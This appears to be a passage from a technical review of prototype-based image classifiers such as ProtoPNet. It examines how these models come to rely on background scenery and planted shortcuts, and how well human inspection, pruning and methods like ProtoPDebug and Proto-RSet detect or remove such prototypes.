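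In one control experiment, they replaced the target vector for each bird with one of two arbitrary vectors, depending on whether it was a waterbird or a landbird. Worst-group accuracy was still 90.2% on synthetic pictures like those used in training, but it fell to 11.7% on real photos. A classifier can therefore learn to handle pasted backgrounds without becoming reliable on natural ones.

A low worst-group score can also have causes other than the background. *Attention IoU* (2025) reports results for classifiers trained on versions of Waterbirds with different degrees of correlation between the kind of bird and the background. Worst-group accuracy was 81% at 50% correlation, where the background gives no clue to the kind of bird, and 21% at 100%. The 19% error rate at 50% must have other causes, such as birds that are hard to recognise.

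As the correlation increased, the classifiers' heat maps also moved from the bird to the background. The location of the evidence can therefore be informative when averaged over many photos and compared between models that differ only in training data. The KMEx figure has no such comparison.

### Prototype models on Waterbirds

Nobody appears to have published a test of ProtoPNet or its successors on Waterbirds. The nearest results come from two models that work differently.

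*Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) uses prototypes that stand for whole images instead of parts. To interpret each one, the paper shows the ten validation images closest to it, with descriptions from ChatGPT. One waterbird prototype groups small seabirds in bamboo forests and other land scenes, so the background affects which images it matches.

Yet the model has strong worst-group accuracy. Waterbirds on land are the rarest group in the training data, with 56 photos, and a prototype that represents them could help the model recognise them. So a prototype can reflect the scenery and still make the classifier less dependent on the usual link between bird and background.

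*Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) tests a model that divides each photo into segments and uses a selection of them to classify it. For 1,000 test images, the experimenters made one version that kept only the selected segments and another that kept only the rest of the photo. They filled the removed areas with the image's average colour and did not retrain the model. The columns for matching and unusual backgrounds each give the accuracy for two groups:

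| Input | Average | Matching background | Unusual background |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the usual segments | 84.7% | 97.6%, 98.2% | 70.5%, 77.0% |
| Foreground only | 84.1% | 88.7%, 89.3% | 78.1%, 84.1% |
| Background only | 61.3% | 90.6%, 97.3% | 30.3%, 34.5% |

Removing the background lowers accuracy by about 9 points for birds on their usual background and raises it by 7 to 8 points for birds on an unusual one. The model was therefore using the background, which helped in some photos and caused errors in others. Average accuracy hardly changes because these two effects nearly cancel out.

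The test separates bird from background imperfectly because the foreground is made of segments the model chose, not a human-drawn outline of the bird. A filled area can also leave a visible bird shape in the background-only version, which may be one reason accuracy for birds on unusual backgrounds is about 30% instead of close to zero. A researcher could run a similar test on ProtoPNet with CUB's object masks, which would avoid the first problem.

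### Moving a misleading patch to another place

Another test is to insert one suspicious patch into a photo, instead of replacing the whole background, and see whether the classifier's answer changes. Rosenzweig, Sicking and colleagues (2021) did this in *Patch Shortcuts* with street scenes from a driving dataset, where the task was to decide whether a picture contained a car.

They trained two networks on the same pictures: a BagNet, in which each cell depends on a square of only 17 by 17 pixels, and an ordinary ResNet-50. They treated the ResNet-50 as a black box, which means that they looked only at its answers and not at its internal calculations. The search for shortcuts had three steps:

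1. They used the BagNet to score every patch as evidence for a car and kept those in the top 1%.
2. They used human-made outlines of the objects to discard any patch that contained part of a car. The patches that remained showed things such as bins, kerbs and buildings.
3. They copied each patch into 198 different positions in its own picture, one at a time, and gave the altered pictures to both networks.

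The patches came from pictures without cars that at least one of the networks had classified correctly. The insertions raised the share of these pictures wrongly labelled "car" from 37% to 65% for the BagNet and from 10% to 20% for the ResNet-50. The patches therefore affected the black-box ResNet-50 too, but much less than they affected the BagNet used to find them.

Pasting in any patch creates artificial edges, which might confuse a network by themselves. Rosenzweig and colleagues checked this with three kinds of control patch:

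| Inserted patch | Average number of positions, out of 198, that misled the ResNet-50 |
|---|---|
| Suspected shortcut | 20.6 |
| Random patch without a car | 11.9 |
| Suspected shortcut, replaced by its average colour | 8.0 |
| Suspected shortcut, with its pixels shuffled | 5.3 |

The suspected shortcuts were the most effective, so their content matters. But random patches worked more than half as often as they did, so an experiment without controls would have greatly exaggerated the effect. The ResNet-50 was also sensitive to position. It was most affected by patches in the lower part of the picture, where cars usually appear, and almost unaffected by patches above street level.

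The same method would suit KMEx. A researcher could copy a square of water from an albatross photo into photos of other birds and count how often the answer changed to albatross, with random and shuffled squares as controls. Testing the original ResNet34 as well as the patch vote would be important because they share a backbone but combine the cells differently, and the driving experiment shows that a cue can strongly affect one classifier and only weakly affect another.

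### Is habitat a fair clue?

If such a test did show that water changes the answer, whether this counts as a fault would depend on what the classifier is for. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines a correlation as spurious if it links the label to a feature that isn't relevant to the intended task. A shortcut occurs when a model bases its decision on such a correlation. Habitat is irrelevant by definition if the task is to recognise birds by their appearance, but not if the task is to classify them by habitat.

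The paper also separates correlations that exist in the world from those created by how people collect data. Waterbirds spend more time near water, but a photographer's signature that appears only on pictures of waterbirds is unrelated to the birds themselves. CUB's backgrounds probably contain both kinds. Ducks are often on water because they live there, but the photos on Flickr also reflect where photographers can easily get close to them, such as city parks.

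Birdwatchers have good reason to use the first kind. Suppose a blurred photo shows either a house wren or a marsh wren, and the two are equally common in the area. The visible plumage is twice as likely for a house wren, but reeds appear 20 times as often behind marsh wrens. If the two clues are independent, the odds are 10 to 1 in favour of the marsh wren. A classifier that ignored the reeds would choose the house wren, the less likely species.

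A classifier can give even a fair clue too much weight. The reeds are one piece of evidence whether they fill five cells or 40, but a patch vote counts each of those cells separately. ProtoPNet can similarly overcount the reeds if several prototypes of one species match them.

The clue also stops being useful in places such as a rescue centre. A birdwatcher there knows to ignore the surroundings, but ProtoPNet's final layer gives a match with reeds the same weight wherever the photo was taken.

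## Can people find a shortcut by looking at prototypes?

If ProtoPNet relies on a shortcut, a person looking through its prototypes should be able to see it and delete the prototypes responsible. Habitat is a poor test of this idea because nobody knows exactly how much a classifier trained on CUB relies on it. Some researchers have therefore planted shortcuts themselves, so they know what there is to find.

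### A yellow square on every stop sign

Gautam and colleagues ran such a test in the paper that introduced PRP. They took traffic signs from LISA, a dataset of video frames filmed from a moving car, and sorted them into five classes: stop, yield, warning, restriction and speed limit. They then added a yellow square resembling a sticky note to the bottom of every stop sign in the training images. They trained ProtoPNet on these images with a ResNet34 backbone and ten prototypes per class.

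The trained network had clearly learned the shortcut. It recognised every stop sign in a test set where all of them had the square, but only 6.5% of the same signs without it, which is worse than guessing among five classes.

The drawings did not make this clear. Gautam and colleagues upsampled the similarity maps of the ten stop-sign prototypes, and none of them plainly highlighted the square. Prototypes 6 and 8 seemed to cover part of it. When the experimenters removed prototypes singly and in pairs, accuracy on signs with squares fell only if 6 or 8 was among them, and it fell most without both. They then retrained the final layer:

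| Prototypes in use | Signs with the square | Signs without it |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 100% | 6.5% |
| All except 6 and 8 | 21.6% | 38.2% |
| All except 6 and 8, final layer retrained | 88.8% | 38.2% |

The removal seemed to eliminate most of the shortcut's effect, but retraining the final layer restored most of the accuracy on signs with squares and none on clean signs. Retraining that layer does not change the prototypes, and the two test sets differ only in the square. The eight remaining prototypes must therefore have carried information about the square, although their drawings did not show it.

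### What PRP revealed

The PRP drawings come from a second network, for which Gautam and colleagues put the square on only half of the training stop signs. It recognised 100% of test signs with the square and 94.6% of those without it. Upsampling suggested that prototypes 4 and 9 had learned the square, but after removing those two prototypes, the network still recognised 100% of signs with the square.

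On a test photo with a square, the upsampled maps highlighted broad areas, often beside the square. PRP placed relevance on the square for all ten prototypes, and strongly for seven. One PRP map marked both the square and the letters "ST", two separate areas that had contributed to a single match.

These maps explain why removing two prototypes had so little effect, but they could also mislead. A viewer who saw ten maps centred on the square might conclude that the network could not recognise signs without it, but the network still recognised nearly 95% of clean signs. Two of the ten prototypes also scored highly on random noise, so their maps are weak evidence of what the prototypes had learned. Gautam and colleagues knew where the square was when they read the maps, and they did not test whether someone who didn't know would find it.

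In another version of the experiment, looking at the prototypes did reveal the shortcut. Gautam and colleagues put the square on 15% of the training stop signs and labelled those signs as speed limits. The network then recognised only 1% of stop signs with a square, and one speed-limit prototype visibly showed the square. Removing that prototype raised recognition of these stop signs to just 6.5%, and retraining the final layer lowered it to 2.5%. According to PRP, almost all the speed-limit prototypes responded to the square, which the ordinary way of drawing them had not shown.

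A program can also search the PRP maps. Gautam and colleagues used several clustering methods to divide the stop-sign images into two groups, based on ten maps per image. The best method separated images with and without the square perfectly when half of them had it, and with 98% accuracy when a fifth did. Clustering needs some images without the square, so it doesn't work when every stop sign has one.

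### Six people and a bamboo forest

The people who judged the stop-sign prototypes had added the square themselves. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) instead recruited six users and asked them to pick out misleading prototypes. They tested PIP-Net, a successor of ProtoPNet, on Waterbirds.

For each prototype, the users saw the ten training patches that activated it most. Some of the scenery was easy to recognise, and two of the original model's most active prototypes showed bamboo. Enouen and Galhotra removed whatever each user had marked and tested the model again. Worst-group accuracy rose from 71.9% to 74.4%, an increase about as large as the variation between runs. Average accuracy was 92.6%, still 18 points higher than worst-group accuracy.

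The scenery may not account for all of that gap, but the result resembles the one for stop signs. Enouen and Galhotra point out that the remaining prototypes may partly encode the same scenery. They also suggest that the model may have relied on the scenery so heavily that it never learned enough about the birds.

### Do people notice a patch that misses the bird?

A larger study, *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili, 2023), asked ordinary people to judge prototypes without any planted shortcut. It recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The workers had to pass a qualification test, and each batch of ten questions included two with known answers to catch careless responses.

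The study covered six prototype models trained on images of birds, cars, and a set of cats, dogs and their wild relatives. It also included ACE, a method that groups similar image segments into concepts but does not classify them. Two of the models are variants of ProtoPNet. Deformable ProtoPNet lets the pieces of a prototype shift relative to each other, and SPARROW adds training terms meant to make prototypes distinct and narrow in scope.

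Davoodi and colleagues outlined only the area with activation above 70% instead of using ProtoPNet's usual rectangles, because the rectangles could hide reliance on the background. In one of their examples, the activation lies on the background, but the rectangle around it also includes part of the animal.

The workers answered three kinds of question:

- Which of two prototypes has the better highlighted patch? A good patch had to contain identifying parts of the subject and nothing else. Workers were told to imagine someone pointing at it and saying that the picture showed a bird because of this part.
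- Which of two prototypes looks more like the region it matched in a new photo?
- Which class did the model choose, given its ten most active prototypes, the regions they matched, their relative scores and their class numbers?

For the first two, Davoodi and colleagues ran one version with a forced choice and another that also allowed "both" and "none". The table uses the second version, which shows how often workers found a prototype or a match acceptable:

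| Method | Acceptable prototype | Acceptable match | Model's choice guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | – |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| ACE | 53.3% | 30.6% | – |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |

People reject many prototypes when they know what to look for. About a third of ProtoPNet's failed the test. But the workers didn't give reasons, and a patch could fail because it lay on a branch, included some sky or showed feathers too plain to identify the bird, so the figures don't measure how often people notice the background. The workers also had instructions that directed their attention to the subject, and a user of a bird app wouldn't have those.

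Xu-Darme and colleagues found that upsampling placed 35.4% of ProtoTree's prototypes on the background, which makes its 89.6% score from people seem surprising. But they trained ProtoTree on full bird photos, whereas Davoodi and colleagues cropped theirs, used a smaller backbone and included two other datasets. A reassuring score from people can therefore depend on the cropping, backbone and datasets.

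Workers accepted the matches much less often than the prototypes. Even for TesNet, they accepted fewer than half of the matches. A person might approve of a prototype on a warbler's wing stripe and then find that the classifier has matched it to something that looks quite different.

Workers could easily guess the choice of every model except ProtoPool, whose prototypes can each belong to several classes. But they could often do this without understanding the visual evidence, because class numbers and relative scores appeared beside the pictures and they could look for the class with the most and strongest matches. The task would have been just as easy if those matches had all been on water. Davoodi and colleagues also left out photos on which the model changed its answer when restricted to ten prototypes. For ProtoPool on birds, only 12% of answers stayed the same under that restriction.

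### Trust in wrong answers

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021), a framework for testing visual explanations on people, examines whether an explanation can help someone tell when the classifier is wrong. Its 19 studies, with 50 participants each, compared ProtoPNet and ProtoTree with BagNet and GradCAM, a method that draws a heat map of the regions important to an ordinary network.

In the agreement task, participants saw one answer with its explanation and said how confident they were that it was correct. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible answers and had to pick the correct answer. Kim and colleagues hid the species names so that participants couldn't rely on their own knowledge of birds. They also simplified the displays, showing only the last two decisions in ProtoTree's tree.

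The results on CUB were as follows. The last column covers photos that the model had classified correctly, where guessing would score 25%:

| Method | Right answers believed | Wrong answers believed | Right answer found among four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

Participants believed more than half of the wrong answers from every method. ProtoPNet's explanations helped somewhat, because participants believed its right answers about 20 percentage points more often than its wrong ones. For ProtoTree, the difference was only 3 points.

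Kim and colleagues attribute the misplaced trust to confirmation bias, the tendency to see evidence as supporting what one already believes. However, no group judged the answers without explanations. Such a group would have had no basis for judging, since the species names were hidden. The study therefore shows that people often miss a wrong answer even when they see an explanation, but it can't show how much explanations increase trust.

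Participants weren't asked whether a prototype lay on the bird. The closest evidence comes from GradCAM, for which Kim and colleagues found almost no correlation between people's confidence and three measures of how well the heat map was placed on the object. If the same holds for prototypes, people may not be much more suspicious when a prototype matches a branch, unless someone has told them to check.

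People still valued explanations. To choose a model without them, participants wanted it to be more accurate, on average by 6.2 points for a low-risk use such as naming birds and by 10.9 points for a high-risk one such as driving. ProtoPNet lost at most 3.5 points of accuracy on cropped photos in its original tests, so many people would accept that loss to get explanations, even though the explanations often don't help them catch mistakes.

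Davoodi and colleagues criticise HIVE for relying on fine-grained ratings, which people interpret differently, for hiding the models' scores, and for using rectangles. Their results still agree with HIVE that what the models score as similar often doesn't look similar to people. In HIVE, the correlation between ProtoTree's similarity scores and human ratings was just 0.06. For ProtoPNet, the comparison found no significant link, but it was too small to rule one out.

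### Similar to the network, different to the eye

A more fundamental objection to prototypes is that the network's measure of similarity may not match human judgement. Chen and colleagues reported that the regions closest to a ProtoPNet prototype generally show the same thing, such as the head of a black-footed albatross. But training doesn't compare the network's distances with human judgement. The classifier only needs a bird's features to lie closer to the right species' prototypes than to those of other species.

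Davoodi and colleagues gave TesNet a single prototype for each of the seven animal classes. It reached about 88% accuracy, although the prototypes looked very little like the regions they matched.

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested the mismatch in both directions on CUB. They first made ProtoPNet treat regions that look different to people as similar, by adding noise to photos of birds. The noise was too faint for people to notice and was chosen so that a prototype of a bird's head would match the stomach instead. The classifier still named the species correctly, but its explanation no longer made sense. With ResNet34, they could move at least one of the five best matches in this way in 93% of the photos they tried.

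Such noise doesn't occur by accident, so this result says more about what is possible than about everyday use. The test in the other direction is more realistic. Hoffmann and colleagues chose 100 of the 200 species at random and saved their training photos as heavily compressed JPEG files. Compression leaves faint traces that people hardly notice, and a real dataset could acquire them if photos of different species came from different sources. The traces had become a shortcut, as the accuracy of the trained networks shows:

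| Backbone | Test photos compressed like the training photos | Original test photos |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 80.2% | 44.8% |
| ResNet34 | 82.1% | 46.1% |
| VGG19 | 81.1% | 49.6% |

Photos of 100 of the species are identical in both test sets, so the whole loss in average accuracy comes from the other 100, whose photos were compressed. Accuracy on those species must therefore have fallen by more than the averages show, by about 72 points with ResNet34.

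A good drawing could mark the yellow square because it had a position. Compression affects the entire photo, including the bird, so a prototype can be on a bird's head and still respond to the traces of compression there. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the similarity scores dropped sharply for the original photos, even though the matched regions looked the same to people. Compressing a random half of the training photos, whatever the species, largely removed the problem. However, a developer would have to suspect the file format before trying this, and looking at the prototypes would not raise that suspicion.

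In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) replaced the prototypes of ProtoViT, a prototype model built on a vision transformer, with regions from photos of cars. After some further training, the best version still identified bird species with 85.7% accuracy, compared with 87.2% for the same model with bird prototypes. The smallest version lost almost 7 points.

Some of the new pairings make some visual sense, such as a black wing and a black car door. Others, such as a bird's belly and a headlight, are harder to explain. The car regions were selected because their features were close to those the model already used, so the result doesn't mean that any picture would work. But it does mean that high accuracy is no evidence that a prototype's picture explains the match. People would notice a car in a bird classifier, but they would have no reason to question a picture of a wing,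 even if the classifier were responding only to its dark colour.

### Would clearer drawings or smaller regions help?

One reply is that the prototypes are sound and only their presentation needs work. *LucidPPN* (Pach, Rymarczyk and colleagues, 2024) tries to show people which property of a region matters. Its model processes shape and texture from a greyscale photo and colour from a small colour version, then combines the two. Each prototype appears as grey patches, colour patches and a bar of the colours it responds to. The prototypes of every species also correspond to the same body parts, which makes candidate species easier to compare.

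A PIP-Net prototype shows patches in full colour, so a viewer can't tell from it whether the colour or the shape produced the match. PIP-Net's accuracy depends heavily on colour, and fell from 83.9% to 53.0% when Pach and colleagues shifted the hues in the CUB photos. LucidPPN's accuracy fell from 81.9% to 71.7%, and its greyscale part was unaffected.

In one test, 60 people had to guess which of two species a model had chosen, without seeing its scores. Half saw explanations from PIP-Net and half from LucidPPN. Those shown LucidPPN's clearer display were right 67.9% of the time, compared with 60.0% for PIP-Net and 50% expected from guessing. Both models had classified every photo correctly, so the test doesn't show whether people would spot a mistake or a shortcut. Pach and colleagues acknowledge that the regions LucidPPN displays still don't contain all the evidence.

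Another reply is to make the evidence local, so that people see what the model used. Sacha and colleagues' training method makes ProtoPNet's evidence more local by blacking out everything beyond a prototype's active region. BagNet goes further by using small patches. Yet HIVE participants who saw BagNet's heat maps of birds picked the right answer from four options less often than those who saw ProtoPNet's prototypes. When asked which species BagNet had chosen, they were right only 50.4% of the time, although they only had to pick the map with the most red, because the maps for the leading species looked too much alike. BagNet shows no prototypes, so this result doesn't directly test local prototypes, but it shows that precise locations don't guarantee an explanation people can use.

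Smaller regions would help a viewer tell a wing from the water beside it, but they would not have helped anyone notice the compressed photos. JPEG compression works on 8-by-8-pixel blocks, so even a 17-by-17-pixel patch in the middle of a bird's back would contain traces of it.

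## Can background prototypes be removed or prevented?

Removing a prototype from a ProtoPNet is easy. Setting its final-layer weights to zero stops it from adding to any species' score. Choosing which prototypes to remove is harder, and removing what the network has learned about the background is harder still. Researchers have tried automatic rules, human reviewers, and changes to training that stop background prototypes from forming.

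### ProtoPNet's pruning rule

Chen and colleagues noticed that the training regions nearest to a prototype mostly come from photos of its own species. When they come from several species, the prototype usually shows background. ProtoPNet can therefore prune likely background prototypes without object masks or human help.

In *Learning Support and Trivial Prototypes for Interpretable Image Classification*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) applied the rule by finding the six cells in the training photos nearest to each prototype and keeping the prototype if at least three came from its own species. After projection, a prototype is identical to one training cell, which is always among the six, so only two of the other five need to come from its species.

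They tested the rule on a ProtoPNet with a VGG19 backbone and cropped CUB photos:

| Stage | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before pruning | 78.2% |
| After pruning | 74.4% |
| After refitting the final layer | 78.0% |

Pruning removed 666 prototypes, a third of the total, and accuracy fell by 3.8 points. Pruning also upsets the balance between species, so the drop doesn't prove that the removed prototypes helped to identify birds. A species that loses six of its ten prototypes has fewer left to add to its score than a species that loses one. Refitting the final layer can correct this imbalance, and it restored nearly all the lost accuracy.

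The rule has a blind spot, as three invented prototypes show:

| Prototype | Six nearest training cells | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sky, for a warbler | 1 from its own species, 5 from others | Removed |
| Brown feathers, for a sparrow | 2 from its own species, 4 from other sparrows | Removed |
| Open water, for an albatross | 5 from its own species, 1 from a gull | Kept |

The rule measures how closely a prototype is tied to one species, but a close tie also makes scenery useful as a shortcut. The open water passes the test because it is distinctive, and it could work as a shortcut for the same reason. The plain sky appears behind so many species that it could hardly work as one. The rule can also discard real plumage that several species share.

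This may partly explain why background overlap barely fell when Schlinge and colleagues pruned their ProtoPNet. Their pruning also removed far fewer prototypes.

### ProtoPDebug

A person can recognise water even if it appears behind only one species. Bontempelli and colleagues use this in ProtoPDebug, a program that shows a reviewer each prototype on the five training photos it matches most strongly. The reviewer marks any match that looks like background, and the program adds that region's feature vectors to a list of forbidden examples. The reviewer can forbid an example for one species or all of them, and can also approve good examples.

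ProtoPDebug then trains the model further with two extra terms in the loss:

- forgetting loss = the average, over all species, of the highest similarity between any of the species' prototypes and any of its forbidden examples;
- remembering loss = minus the average, over all species, of the lowest similarity between any of the species' prototypes and any of its approved examples.

Suppose a swallow species has two prototypes, with similarities of 4.0 and 0.5 to a forbidden branch. The larger similarity, 4.0, is added to the sum for the forgetting loss, so training pushes the first prototype away from the branch. The species keeps both prototypes, and the loss rises again if either one comes to resemble the branch closely.

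In the experiment with coloured squares on the training photos of three species, the reviewer forbade one example of each colour. With these three examples, ProtoPDebug did as well on the test photos as a ProtoPNet trained without any squares. An earlier method, IAIA-BL, penalises prototypes for matching pixels that a person has marked as irrelevant, and it did worse even with those pixels marked in every training photo. But ProtoPDebug sometimes learned a prototype of water, which nobody had forbidden.

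Bontempelli and colleagues then tried natural backgrounds, using the five species that had suffered most when they shuffled the scenery. They trained on 20 species and corrected only these five, listed here in the same order as species A to E in the earlier table. Precision is again the share of a prototype's activation that falls on the bird:

| Species | F1 before | F1 after | Precision before | Precision after |
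|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-footed albatross | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.83, 0.83 |
| Yellow-bellied flycatcher | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.73, 0.48 | 0.92, 0.91 |
| Green violetear | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.27, 0.93 | 0.90, 0.90 |
| Seaside sparrow | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.79, 0.79 | 0.94, 0.94 |
| Cliff swallow | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.85, 0.86 | 0.84, 0.83 |

The average F1 score rose from 0.56 to 0.62, and average precision rose to 0.88. The paper reports an initial average precision of 0.68, but the ten values in its table average 0.72.

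Moving the prototypes onto the bird did not always improve classification much. Both of the flycatcher's prototypes ended up almost entirely on the bird, but its F1 score rose by only 0.02. The F1 score for the violetear, a hummingbird, rose by 0.16 after one of its prototypes moved off the background.

The corrections took two rounds because new background prototypes appeared after the first. After the reviewer forbade tree branches for the cliff swallow, one of its prototypes showed a chain instead. A reviewer can only forbid background features that have already appeared, so the process has to be repeated until no suspicious prototypes are left.

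Bontempelli and colleagues also switched off projection because it tended to pull prototypes back towards the misleading features. The final prototypes were therefore not exact copies of training cells, which weakens the link between a prototype and its picture. They kept the backbone fixed, so the corrections changed what the prototypes matched but not what each cell encoded.

A test on chest X-rays gives better evidence that such corrections can help when conditions change. The model had to detect COVID-19 in images from different collections than its training images. Its F1 score rose from 0.26 to 0.54 after a reviewer forbade cues such as areas outside the body.

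### Proto-RSet and its ellipsoid of models

ProtoPDebug has to retrain the model after each round of corrections. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with a method called Proto-RSet, which computes in advance a Rashomon set, a set of models that perform almost equally well. When a user rejects a prototype, Proto-RSet picks a model from the set that doesn't use it.

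All the models in the set share one backbone and one list of prototypes. They differ only in the weights of the final layer, where each prototype has a single weight for its own species. Near the best weights, the loss rises approximately like the sides of a bowl, so the acceptable weights fill an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere with one dimension per prototype:

(w − w\*)ᵀ H (w − w\*) ≤ 2(θ − L\*)

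Here w is a list of weights, w\* is the best list and L\* is its loss. The limit θ is the highest loss the user will accept. Donnelly and colleagues usually set it 10% above L\*. The matrix H describes how fast the loss rises as the weights move away from w\*, one at a time and in pairs.

Suppose L\* is 0.50 and θ is 0.55, so the right-hand side is 0.10. Two prototypes each have a weight of 1 and tend to match the same photos. In H, each has a value of 0.40 on its own, and the value for the pair is 0.38. If the first weight drops to 0 and nothing else changes, the left-hand side is 0.40, which is too high. If the second weight also rises from 1 to 1.95, the left-hand side becomes

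0.40 − 2 × 0.38 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.95² ≈ 0.04

which is within the limit. Proto-RSet can therefore remove the first prototype by relying more on the second. Donnelly and colleagues show a real case in which removing one prototype roughly doubled the weight of another. If no adjustment of the other weights is enough, the program warns the user that the prototype can't be removed within the limit.

### Thirty-one users and a hundred coloured squares

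To test Proto-RSet on ordinary users, Donnelly and colleagues added a coloured square to every training photo of 100 CUB species, using a different colour for each species. Each square was a fifth of the photo's width and height and appeared in a random position. The training photos of the other 100 species had no squares, nor did any validation or test photos. From many trained networks, the researchers chose one that did much better on training photos than on validation photos, a sign that it had learned the squares.

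The chosen network had 1,509 prototypes, and the researchers judged that 27 clearly showed only a square. They asked people recruited online to remove every prototype that focused entirely on a square. Of the 51 people who finished, the researchers rejected 20 who had found at most two of the 27 or had removed more than two prototypes from photos without squares. The remaining 31 removed 80.8 prototypes on average and took 33.6 minutes.

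Donnelly and colleagues then applied each user's choices with four methods:

| Method | Computing time | Change in validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 minutes | −0.5 points |
| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 minutes | +0.8 points |
| Plain deletion | 0.0 minutes | −6.4 points |
| Deletion, then retraining the final layer | 8.4 minutes | −0.6 points |

ProtoPDebug has the best average, but its results varied widely between users, with a standard deviation of 10.4 points compared with 0.7 for Proto-RSet. Retraining the final layer preserved accuracy about as well as Proto-RSet did, which was also true after pruning. The main advantages of Proto-RSet are its speed, its warnings and the guarantee that a removed prototype keeps a weight of zero. The retraining in this comparison only penalised the weights of removed prototypes, so some could grow back.

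Donnelly and colleagues also compared the models that resulted from the choices of one user who had found all 27 prototypes. In the ProtoPDebug model, 21 prototypes (6.3%) still focused on squares, compared with 7 (0.5%) in the Proto-RSet model. The user had not marked any of those 7.

These results come from people who were told what to look for and who passed a check on their answers. They don't show how many users would notice a square, or something less obvious like a patch of reeds, without being told.

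They also leave open whether the corrected network still used the squares. The validation photos had none, so a prototype of a square would rarely match them closely, and removing it should make little difference. A better test would add a square of the wrong colour to a photo and check whether the prediction changed. In the stop-sign experiment, refitting the final layer after such a removal brought back most of the shortcut. Proto-RSet also adjusts the final layer while leaving the backbone and remaining prototypes unchanged, so the shortcut could return there too.

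### A skin-lesion prototype that could not go

Removing a background prototype can reduce a classifier's accuracy. In one test on skin lesions, though, accuracy rose slightly after prototypes were removed. Donnelly and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet to sort images of lesions into seven categories. Of its 21 prototypes, they picked out ten that either missed the lesion or duplicated another prototype. Proto-RSet removed nine of them, and test accuracy went from 70.4% to 71.0%.

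Proto-RSet reported that no model within the limit could exclude the tenth prototype, which seemed to show a misleading feature. The researchers removed all ten anyway, and accuracy fell to 57.9%.

The model clearly depended on that prototype, but it is less clear why. It may have used something outside the lesion. There were also so few prototypes for seven categories that the tenth may have been one of the last in its category. If so, removing it would have hurt performance wherever it was on the image.

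Donnelly and colleagues solved the problem by adding 25 candidate prototypes, each copied from a random cell in the training images. They removed the nine that showed mostly background, along with the original ten. The final model had 27 prototypes and the same accuracy as the original, 70.4%. The rejected prototype therefore could not be removed earlier only because the first set had no good substitute.

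### Focal similarity in ProtoPool

Another approach is to train the model so that fewer background prototypes form. ProtoPool's score, focal similarity, is a prototype's highest similarity to any cell in the photo minus its average similarity across all cells. Rymarczyk and colleagues introduced it because an ordinary prototype can score highly even when every cell resembles it, which allows it to come to represent the background.

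In a photo with 49 cells, suppose that a matching cell scores 6 and every other cell scores 0.5:

| What the prototype matches | Matching cells | Average | Focal similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 30 | 3.87 | 2.13 |
| Wing bar | 2 | 0.72 | 5.28 |
| Twig | 1 | 0.61 | 5.39 |

Under ProtoPNet's rule, the sky, the twig and the wing bar would all score 6. Focal similarity cuts the sky's score by almost two thirds, but it scores the twig slightly higher than the wing bar. This is because it gives higher scores to small features, whether or not they belong to the bird.

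Focal similarity barely affected accuracy, which was 85.5% with it and 85.3% without it. Rymarczyk and colleagues also asked 40 online workers to rate how salient the highlighted feature was, from 1 to 5. ProtoPool averaged 3.66 with focal similarity and 2.85 without it, and ProtoTree averaged 2.87. These ratings don't show that the prototypes were on the birds, because a twig against a clear sky is also salient. In the ProtoMask comparison, more than half of ProtoPool's highlighted pixels were on the background.

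### Prototypes close to a rival species

Wang and colleagues attribute some background prototypes to the separation cost, which pushes the prototypes of different species as far apart as possible. Matching different scenery is an easy way to separate them. When they trained a model on five kinds of bird, some prototypes of the Laysan albatross and the sooty albatross showed the sea surface.

The ST-ProtoPNet model adds prototypes that training pulls towards those of other species. These are called support prototypes, after the support vectors of an older type of classifier, which are the training examples closest to the boundary between two classes. The usual prototypes, which are far from the boundary, are called trivial prototypes.

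The closeness loss pulls the support prototypes together. For each pair of species, it finds the two prototypes that are least alike and makes them more similar. The model still has to tell the species apart, so the prototypes tend to represent features that related birds share in slightly different forms. In one example, a prototype shows a Laysan albatross's head, and the nearest prototype from another species shows a sooty albatross's head.

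ST-ProtoPNet trains both kinds of prototype on a shared backbone and adds their scores. Wang and colleagues measured how well the heat maps stayed on the bird in uncropped CUB photos, using a VGG19 backbone. The first measure is the share of activation inside the bird's mask. The second divides the average activation outside the bird by the average inside, so a lower figure is better:

| Model | Share inside the bird | Outside/inside ratio |
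|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 48.7% | 37.3% |
| Trivial prototypes only | 63.1% | 34.5% |
| Support prototypes only | 63.9% | 28.7% |
| ST-ProtoPNet | 66.4% | 28.1% |

On the first measure, support prototypes score much better than ProtoPNet but only 0.8 points better than trivial ones. Most of the improvement over ProtoPNet must therefore come from changes the two versions share, including a different similarity formula and a term that keeps each species' prototypes distinct. The closeness loss accounts for more of the improvement on the second measure. These heat maps average the activation of a species' prototypes, so they can't show whether an individual prototype lies on the sea.

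ProtoPNet's pruning rule removed 409 prototypes from a model with support prototypes and 701 from one with trivial prototypes. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that support prototypes are less likely to show background. But the rule misses prototypes that show scenery specific to one species, so a low count doesn't rule out these more harmful background prototypes.

ST-ProtoPNet is also more accurate. With VGG19 on uncropped photos and 40 prototypes per species, it scored 80.2%, while ProtoPNet scored 74.2% and an ordinary network 71.3%.

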